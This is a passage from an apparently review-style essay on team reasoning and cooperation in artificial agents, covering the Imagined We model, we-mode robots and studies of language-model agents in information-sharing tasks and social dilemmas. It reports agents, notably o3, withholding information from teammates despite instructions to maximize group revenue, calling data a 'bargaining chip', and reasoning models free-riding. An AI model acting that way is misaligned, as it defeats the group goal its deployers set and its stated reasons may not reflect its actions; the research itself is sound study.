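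This procedure is a good answer to the problem of ties, which Gold and Sugden's schema leaves open, but a worse answer to Hi-Lo. Suppose the two possible goals are matching on high and matching on low, and the players start out thinking both are equally likely. The procedure then leads them to low as often as to high, because the update depends on what "we" seem to be doing and ignores which goal is better. The designer could start the agents off favoring high, but the agents would still never compare the goals themselves, which is the first thing a team reasoner does.

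### Shared intentions against shared rewards

Tang and colleagues compared the model with people and with hunters trained on a shared reward. The stags ran faster than the hunters, so the hunters had to work together, and any touch of a stag earned the team 1 point. Eleven teams of three students played without communicating and had 20 trials each with one, two and four stags.

The reward-sharing hunters all received the same reward and learned through MADDPG, a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm. The Imagined We hunters, in their second step, planned the chase using a policy that was also trained with MADDPG, on a single stag. The two models are therefore identical when there is one stag. With two or four, the Imagined We hunters inferred which stag to chase and reused the one-stag policy, while the researchers trained new reward-sharing hunters for each number of stags.

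| Team | What happened to the score as stags were added | Share of the variation in scores explained by the number of stags |
|---|---|---|
| People | Higher with four than with one or two | 31% |
| Imagined We | No significant change | 7% |
| Reward sharing | Fell with two, and again with four | 86% |

People also had the largest share of high-quality touches, followed by the Imagined We hunters and then the reward-sharing hunters. Tang and colleagues counted a touch as high quality if it lasted at least three time steps, which suggests that the hunters had cornered the stag. They chose this measure after seeing the results, and they had not told either the people or the models to aim for it.

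Tang and colleagues' evidence that the Imagined We hunters were better at sticking to one target is less consistent. With two stags, these hunters concentrated their touches on one animal more than the reward-sharing hunters did, but with four, the reported result is the opposite. Unless that is a misprint, it contradicts their conclusion that reward-sharing teams failed to cooperate because the members pursued different goals.

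To see how well the models fitted in with people, the researchers replaced one person in each recorded hunt with a model hunter. The Imagined We hunter touched the stags in proportions closer to those of the original team. But the other hunters were recordings and couldn't react, so this tested whether the model could follow people, not whether the model and people could work together.

A later study, *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, tested mixed teams more fully. Teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and people's experience of the teamwork was similar. Replacing more of the people with reward-sharing hunters made both the performance and the experience worse. In one demonstration, two people first chased the same animal while a reward-sharing hunter chased another. Then one of the people gave up on their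 joint target, and all three ended up chasing different animals.

The Imagined We hunters learned to chase from a shared reward, so these results don't show that a shared intention can replace one. The designer also gave them a list of possible targets and the rule that all three hunters pursue the same one. The reward-sharing hunters had to learn by trial and error that it helps to choose a single target, and with this particular algorithm they didn't. A fairer test would give reward-sharing hunters the same list and train them to agree on a target.

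The rule about staying together also prevents Imagined We hunters from splitting up, even when that would be best for the group. People outscored the model when there were four stags, perhaps because two people could control one stag while the third went after another.

The model also takes cooperation for granted. Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, criticizes shared rewards for assuming that everyone will cooperate, although real partners also want to save themselves effort. The same criticism applies to the Imagined We. Its hunters are uncertain only about which stag "we" want, so nothing they observe could lead them to conclude that a partner is free-riding. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agents can at least detect a competitor. *Theory of Minds* (2019) extends that idea to larger groups. Its model infers who is cooperating with whom among three hunters, surrounded by stags and hares, by comparing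 their movements with those that different group plans would produce. An agent could use such inferences to identify its own group, which Gold and Sugden's schema takes as given.

### Robots in the we-mode

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela distinguished two ways of acting in a group. In the *I-mode*, members act on their own goals, which may include helping the group. In the *we-mode*, they act on the group's goals and see themselves as parts of one agent. We-mode planning for robots dates from 2016 and combines Tuomela's distinction with team reasoning.

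Suppose a person and a robot are building a tower of bricks, and each can take the next brick or wait. Each would most like the other to take the brick. Its second choice is for both to wait, its third is to take the brick itself, and its last is for both to grab the same brick. Waiting is then better for each whatever the other does, so both wait and the tower never gets built.

The first remedy is to replace these preferences with a ranking for the group. The person is closer to the brick, so the group does best if the person takes it and the robot waits, and second best if they swap roles. Both outcomes are now equilibria, which recreates the problem of Hi-Lo. The second remedy is to change the reasoning so that the person and the robot each ask what the two of them should do. Both then conclude that the person should take the brick.

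This model follows the philosophers' theory most closely, but it doesn't satisfy Sugden's condition of mutual benefit, at least for a single brick. The person could have guaranteed her second-best outcome by waiting, but the group's plan gives her the third-best. She gains only if the finished tower, or the robot's work on later bricks, makes up for that loss.

We-mode planning applies the same reasoning to whole plans. The partners agree on how to rate plans, find the best one, work out their own parts and carry them out while watching each other. If two plans tie, one partner can start on either and the other can follow. The robot doesn't need a separate rule for helping. If the person struggles to place a block, the robot looks for the best plan again and may find that it should now hold the tower steady.

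Both partners have to find the same plan, which is difficult because the number of possible plans has no limit and partners who search in different ways can each arrive at a different "best" one. A designer can give several robots the same way of rating plans and the same search method, but can't do this for a human partner. The robot has to guess how she rates plans and correct the guess when she does something unexpected. We-mode planning is also still a sketch that hasn't been tested in experiments, so it is only a conjecture that people would find such robots more predictable.

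### Planning with a partner who wants something else

*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) uses logic to define group planning: a group plans an event if the event happens whenever the members carry out their intentions. This differs from a *coordinated* intention, in which a single agent gets a result by using what it knows about other people's intentions, as a pedestrian does when she crosses because she knows the drivers mean to stop. The definition captures how members' intentions fit together, but it doesn't require the plan to be good. Two Hi-Lo players who both intend to pick low have a group plan to match on low, even though both would do better by matching on high.

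*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) rejects the assumption that partners have identical goals, because real partners differ in what they know, can do and want. Each agent keeps its own beliefs separate from its model of its partner's beliefs. It searches through joint plans by alternating between its own possible moves and its partner's. Agents that modeled their partner's beliefs cooperated more effectively than agents that didn't.

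This approach would suit agents with different principals better than planning as an imagined "we", but it is further from team reasoning. In Hi-Lo, if two agents plan by predicting each other, each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to choose, which is the circularity that team reasoning was meant to avoid.

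## Do language-model agents pursue a group goal when told to?

The hunters and cooks described above could plan as a group because their designers built that ability into them. People who deploy language-model agents usually just tell them to work for the group. The simplest way to test whether the instruction is enough is to use a task in which an agent loses nothing by helping. If the agent still fails to help, it can't be because it was avoiding a loss to itself.

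Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built such a task. Ten agents running on the same model work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each starts with a different share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds each piece, and agents keep a copy of any piece they send.

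The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximize the revenue of the whole system. A finished task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, while sending a piece neither earns nor costs anything. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would therefore have no direct reason to send a piece or refuse, but one that gave any weight to the group's revenue should send it.

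The best policy is to ask every holder for the missing pieces, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so the group can finish about 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks on average, and Yadav and colleagues used that average as the ceiling.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9% of the ceiling and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 64.7%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 16.9%, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50.4%, and GPT-4.1 mini came last with 5.8%. The results barely correlated (0.16) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. But with only eight models, even a fairly strong relationship in either direction could have gone undetected.

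### Unwilling or unable?

A group can score badly because its members don't share, or because they fail to request the right pieces or submit their work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece for every agent, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit.

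| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Thoughts that mention withholding, bargaining or putting own tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
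| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

o3 performed close to the maximum when replies were automated, so it can ask for information and submit tasks. When requests were automated instead, it did as badly as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, sharing information well but asking for it poorly.

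Even moderate reluctance to share hurts performance a lot, because each task needs all four of its pieces. When requests were automatic, o3 agents answered about 62% of them. If each request succeeded independently at that rate, all four pieces would arrive on the first attempt only about 14% of the time.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini mostly fail because they withhold information. The results for o3-mini don't fit this well. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system requested information automatically, but if the only problem were that agents disliked sharing, more reliable requests shouldn't have made the score worse. It also got worse at its own work, submitting only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. Perhaps the agents lost track because they received so many automatic requests, though the researchers didn't test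 this. The experiment shows that these models often fail to send what others need, but it doesn't show that they do so deliberately.

### Do the agents' stated reasons explain their behavior?

The claim that the agents withheld information deliberately rests largely on the "private thoughts" each agent recorded every round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases suggesting intent. One o3 agent planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", and another called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to answer requests first to build goodwill.

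An agent has a reason to bargain if its colleagues share information only in return for something, because giving information away leaves it with less to trade. Ten copies of o3 that all bargain therefore give each other this reason. But it applies only to an agent that is trying to raise its own revenue, and the prompt's instruction was to raise the group's revenue.

A language model can also write down reasons that played no part in its choice. That objection is strong here because the prompt's answer format puts the actions before the thoughts. A model writes its answer in order, so the recorded thoughts can't have caused the actions above them. They could still have influenced later rounds, because each agent saw its earlier thoughts. Reasoning models such as o3 also think before they answer, but the researchers analyzed only the recorded thoughts.

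The thoughts are also a poor guide to how well a group performed. In the runs analysed, o3-mini finished 27 tasks on average and o3 finished 34, yet o3-mini's thoughts almost never mentioned withholding or bargaining. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can hold a correct belief or plan and then act against it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents describe whichever convention they have chosen as the only "natural" one, even as they fail to coordinate on it.

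In its thoughts, o3 describes the task as a market, although the prompt never mentions trade. The automation results are better evidence than these thoughts that o3 fails to share.

### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues separately tried telling the agents the best policy, paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, and hiding the other agents' revenues.

| Model | Told the best policy | Paid for sharing | Scores hidden |
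|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. It did not make the work any easier, so o3 must already have been able to share more than it did. The bonus may have worked as an incentive, or only as a signal to the agents that sharing mattered.

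Yadav and colleagues suggest that bonuses help models that won't share and instructions help models that can't do the work, but only o3 clearly fits this pattern. They classed GPT-5 mini and o3-mini as unwilling to share, yet both improved more when told the best policy than when given bonuses, even though the instruction didn't change their payoffs. These models may not have worked out what the group's goal required of them. In Gold and Sugden's schema, a team reasoner has to know which combination of actions is best for the group, and the instruction supplied that information.

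The effect of hiding the scores is hard to interpret, because the same condition also removed public system messages and each agent's memory of its own thoughts. GPT-4.1 mini gained the most, going from 12 tasks to 25.

Training might make agents share information more reliably, but it can also improve other parts of collaboration without reducing how often agents withhold information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that its method made small Qwen and Gemma models less likely to ignore what their teammates wrote. But a judge found that an agent had withheld information in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after. Agents can also exchange enough information and still fail to combine it into a correct answer, according to an earlier benchmark described in *PerspectiveGap* (2026).

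### Are newer models better teammates?

All eight of these models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the task on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is from *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which used other tests to compare how eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did alone and in teams of copies. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate. Stronger models lost less, though even the best lost some. This is the opposite of what the title *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* suggests, so the gap between o3 and o3-mini may be due more to those two particular models than to capability in general.

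*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 newer models with language-model partners, in 25,960 runs. Gemini 4 Argon came first, ahead of models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It scored 76.6 at its default setting and 82.2 when set to reason for longer. An overall score doesn't show whether the remaining failures come from unwillingness or inability, the question that automating one side of the exchange was meant to answer.

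### Agreeing without messages

Yadav's agents could talk to each other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can coordinate without communicating. It cites Bacharach's work on team reasoning and reuses questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments of Bardsley and colleagues. In each question, a player sees a short list of options, such as five times of the week, and wins only by choosing the same one as an unseen partner. In a control version, players pick whichever option they like.

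The score is the probability that two randomly selected players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives about 1, and with five options, perfect agreement gives 5.

| Players | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
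| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family matched each other's choices about as well as people did, or better, but they matched nearly as well when nobody had asked them to. Trying to coordinate raised people's scores by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham, but raised the models' by only 8–13%. People changed their choices in order to match, whereas the models mostly agreed because they are alike. That similarity is useful, but the models' agreement is weak evidence that they reason about what "we" should choose.

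A shared goal also helps less when the models differ. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, people in Nottingham were clearly better than the models at matching one another's answers. Given five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were four American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. From a list of years, most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

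More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then picked the first option, even though the options were in random order. Telling the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham raised their scores to or above the human level.

The researchers also used a game in which players' interests partly conflict. Two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they assigned it to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The researchers paired GPT-oss with recorded choices by students, varied the instructions, and added up the two players' payoffs.

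| Model | Told to maximize its own payoff | No goal beyond the rules | Told to maximize the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 40.3 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 58.8 | 60.6 | 62.0 |

Two students together earned 51.5 on average, so the larger model did better than a student would have. Instructing the models to pursue the joint payoff added very little, and the choice of model mattered far more. A simple rule that gave each disk to the nearer player earned at least 65.6, so even the larger model had room to improve.

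In a final experiment, models tried to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found. Prompts about landmarks reduced the average error by only 11 meters overall, but by about 170–200 meters when the hiker was found near a landmark. The experiment tests a model's ability to predict people's movements more than its ability to coordinate, because a lost hiker may not be trying to guess where searchers will look.

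Newer models do well when they play copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models play seven kinds of game once, without messages. Each model knew only the payoffs and that its partner was the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven games, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. The title is slightly misleading, because the paper compares scores with the *worst* symmetric Nash equilibrium. A pair that reached the high equilibrium in Hi-Lo would therefore "beat Nash", although that outcome is itself a Nash equilibrium.

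Several smaller models did very badly when each player had to choose a different action. In games between teams of two or three agents, almost every model scored below the baseline once there were three actions to choose from, but the researchers left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna because of the cost. The good results may also depend on models playing with copies of themselves, since *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a test in which leading agents coordinated well with their copies but poorly with other models.

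### Who should adjust?

Agents that share a goal can still duplicate each other's work, as Carlini's did. In *Group Binary Search*, each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn either how far off the total was or only whether it was too high or too low. They can't talk or see each other's numbers.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 17 agents with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. The table shows the average number of rounds to reach the target for models asked to reason step by step. Games ended after 15 rounds.

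| Group size and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, size of error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 2–3 players, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 4–7 players, size of error | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| 4–7 players, direction only | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 10–17 players, size of error | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 12.9 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

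Small groups of both models were faster than people when they knew only the direction of the error. But people always did better when they also knew its size, while Llama 3.3 did worse. If three players learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the total ends up 60 too high. Each should add 10, which requires treating the 30 as the group's correction and making only a share of it.

For every unit of error, human groups corrected by about 0.77 units on average and model groups by about 1.39. Overshooting by this amount slows a group down but shouldn't keep it from reaching the right total, because each new error would be only about 39% as large as the last. The models also kept changing their numbers even when the total was nearly right. If ten players are 3 short, three of them should add 1 and seven should do nothing, but the players aren't told which of them should change.

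People partly solved this because some members kept the same number. In the largest groups, 19% of players never changed their number during a game with full feedback, while no model agent did this. Human groups also got faster from one game to the next, but most model groups didn't. Maini and colleagues tested DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have learned to keep the same number.

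### Labels that split a team

Bacharach thought that people cooperate when they see a problem as one for "us", so a designer might hope to help agents cooperate by giving them an identity. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested an identity that agents often receive by accident, the name of the model they run on. They mixed agents from up to five open-weight families (Gemma 4, GPT-oss, Nemotron 3, Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7) in groups of 9 to 25.

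In one game, the group had to elect a leader. Every agent voted each round and sent a message to two others, and the group succeeded if at least three quarters of the agents chose the same candidate, whoever it was, within 20 rounds. In the other, the agents repeatedly voted to remove a member, by a two-thirds majority, until only a few remained.

When the agents could see each other's model families, they formed camps along those lines. The researchers measured how closely patterns of agreement followed these family labels, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. In the leadership game, the score was between 0.24 and 0.53 with labels and at most 0.08 without. Averaged over the cooperative tasks, labels raised the number of rounds by 30% and tokens by 55%, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

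The camps seem to have formed mostly around the agents' labels, rather than because similar models write and think alike. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen agent might appear as a Gemma, the camps mostly followed the false labels. Arbitrary color names had a similar effect. The agents had nothing to gain from forming camps, which may partly explain the result, since *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) traces most of a large group effect to a task in which agents lose nothing by favoring their own group.

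The results are good evidence that labels which divide a group make it harder for its members to agree. A developer can avoid this problem by hiding model names from the agents. The results don't show whether a shared identity would help, because the researchers never gave all the agents the same label. In Bacharach's terms, the labels gave each agent a smaller "we" to identify with than the group whose goal it was supposed to serve.

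### Do simple games predict teamwork?

If behavior in small games predicted how well a model works in a team, developers could test models cheaply before deploying them. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran 41 open-weight models through six economic games. They then had teams of the same models share a budget while analyzing scientific data and writing a report. The tasks covered ecology, sensor faults, medical biomarkers and mapping. Another language model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

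The table shows how much each grade changed when a model scored one standard deviation higher on a game measure, after adjusting for model size and general ability.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in a weak-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More taken from the pool in a team-production game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
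| The same, when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to avert a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More given to the group in a public-goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The table doesn't show that cooperative models do better, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that the games "robustly predict" team performance. Models that tried harder in the weak-link game wrote less complete but slightly more accurate reports, and models that gave more in the public-goods game wrote less accurate ones. The two measures of taking from a common resource have large, opposite effects on quality, which can happen when measures are too closely related for a regression to separate them. The 3,473 data points come from only 41 models, and the regression has no term for other differences between those models, so the estimates are probably less certain than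 they appear.

Only the team-production game points clearly in one direction for all three grades, and its meaning is unclear. Ten players in two groups of five share a pool of 200 credits, and each takes between 0 and 10 to improve the quality of their own work. A group's output is

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of its five members' qualities),

where a member's quality is a tenth of what they took. Both groups need an output of at least 50 for anyone to be rewarded. If everyone takes 5, each group produces about 23 and the project fails. If everyone takes 6, each produces about 54 and it succeeds. A model that takes little may therefore be showing restraint, or it may be ruining the project for everyone.

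In one of the experiments, asking the models to think about the other players' reasoning moved them closer to the best outcome for the group in the games. The same request made the scientific reports about two percentage points more complete but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality.

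## What happens when cooperating costs the individual agent?

Yadav and colleagues' agents lost nothing by helping each other, so withholding information saved them nothing. In a social dilemma, an agent that helps others gives up some of its own payoff, so one that refuses may be serving its own principal well. Researchers often study such dilemmas with the *public-goods game*, which extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to any number of players.

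Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave language models a version with four players. Each starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them to a pool or keeps them. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally among all four players, including any who kept their points. In general, a player's payoff is

endowment − own contribution + (multiplier × everyone's contributions) / number of players.

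If all four players contribute their 100 points, each ends up with 200, and if nobody contributes, each has 100. A player who keeps her points while the other three contribute ends up with 250, and the others get 150 each. Keeping the points is a dominant strategy because a contributor gets back only 50 of the 100 she puts in, although each contribution raises the group's total by 100.

### Do models that reason at length contribute less?

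Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, which normally answers without reasoning at length. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, it contributed about 60% less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in only a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

They then compared models from five families with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

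| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, without | Prisoner's Dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained a total of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. These totals appear to exclude the points that agents could have kept anyway, which would make 4,000 the maximum. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding, and the GPT-4o agents responded by contributing less. In groups with two of each model, contributions started at 57.5% and settled below half.

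Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6 on contributions. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away, or a group without rewards or punishments. Counting another 20 tokens set aside for rewards and punishments, each agent gets 52 per round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

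| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of decisions to contribute 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
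| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than 90% of its tokens, about as much as people in an earlier experiment with a similar design. People mostly enforced cooperation by punishing, while all the models used rewards more than punishment.

The four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than all the reasoning models, but only the two o1 models free-rode most of the time. At low and medium effort, o3-mini usually gave about half its tokens in every round. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, contrary to the paper's title, but the evidence for this trend is weak because the high-effort version ran only once, as did o1-preview. The high-effort group also earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished, because each punishment destroys four tokens in total.

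### Reasoning, training or wording?

The best evidence that reasoning itself lowers cooperation comes from comparing the same model with and without it. When Li and Shirado turned reasoning on, cooperation collapsed in GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B but barely changed in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model selfish. The content of the reasoning seems to matter, since GPT-4o's last reasoning step in one trial was about maximizing its self-interest. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado note that o1 contributes more when others do, so it does not defect automatically.

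Training also affects how much models cooperate. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open-weight models at three stages of training: after learning to predict text, after imitating example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. When the agents could see the last 40 rounds of a public-goods game, they contributed about 58% of the time at the first stage, 38% at the second and 37% at the third. Models at all three stages gave reasons before choosing, so the difference doesn't come from asking only some of them to reason.

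Most of the drop in cooperation came from training models to imitate examples, before any training on rewards. But the first-stage models may not have been cooperating in a meaningful sense. In one game, they chose to help about 54% of the time, regardless of how much the others gained. Some of the drop could therefore reflect models learning to respond to incentives. Later training can also raise cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed a single model through seven stages, and cooperation rose at one of them.

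The wording of the task can also affect whether models cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal in their prompts, so each model had to supply one, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructed every model to maximize its own points. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off, defected almost every time in *CoopEval*'s one-shot dilemmas. Long reasoning therefore isn't necessary for defection, but the result isn't evidence of a selfish disposition, because defecting was the right way to follow the instruction.

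Smaller changes in wording also affect cooperation. *SODE* (2026) reports that asking a reasoning model to consider the long term kept its cooperation high and steady with a generous partner, but made little difference to a model without built-in reasoning. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), contributions to a public good fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

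Each of the three explanations has some support, but none explains all the results. Plausibly, reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal it gets from the prompt or from training, so longer reasoning would lower cooperation when that goal is the model's own payoff. Testing this would require varying the stated goal and the amount of reasoning in the same models.

### Dilemmas with a story

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when a dilemma looks like a real decision. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the defense ministers of two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster. Each of 15 models played both sides, and the researchers counted how often its choices produced the highest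 total payoff.

The models missed that outcome in 39% of cases. They reached it in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the rate varied widely by model, from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 59% for GPT-5.2, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the Stag Hunts, the average was 57%, even though both sides prefer the best outcome.

The 39% therefore combines two kinds of failure. In the Stag Hunt, the players miss an outcome that both want, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that defects may be giving the best available advice to its minister. When different models played each other, scores fell by six points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

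Cobben and colleagues also changed how they presented the same games. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points. (In Chicken, each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way.) With only the payoffs and no story, the models defected in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. A developer who tests agents on payoffs alone could therefore underestimate how much they would cooperate in deployment, at least for models that respond to a story.

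### A fair share, whatever the risk

High contributions don't necessarily show that a model is taking the group's welfare into account. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses a *collective-risk game*, in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, there is a known probability that they all lose it.

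If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 36 on average when the risk of catastrophe is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does better on average by contributing only when the risk is above one half. Even then, contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium as long as catastrophe is not certain, because no player can reach the target alone. The players have to coordinate on the better equilibrium, as in the Stag Hunt.

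In groups of identical models, four of the five models tested paid about 20 at every positive level of risk, while the fifth, Grok 4.20, paid far more. The table shows what agents paid in total when there was no risk, and what changed when the prompt stated that only their own final payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
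|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the risk is zero, neither a selfish agent nor a team reasoner would contribute, because contributing lowers the group's total and helps nobody. Most of these models seem to have defaulted to contributing an equal share. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually identify which of the two strategies earned more on average, but their contributions hardly changed with the answer.

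The habit works well at high risk if every agent in the group has it. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one member, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the group had no margin to cover the missing payment.

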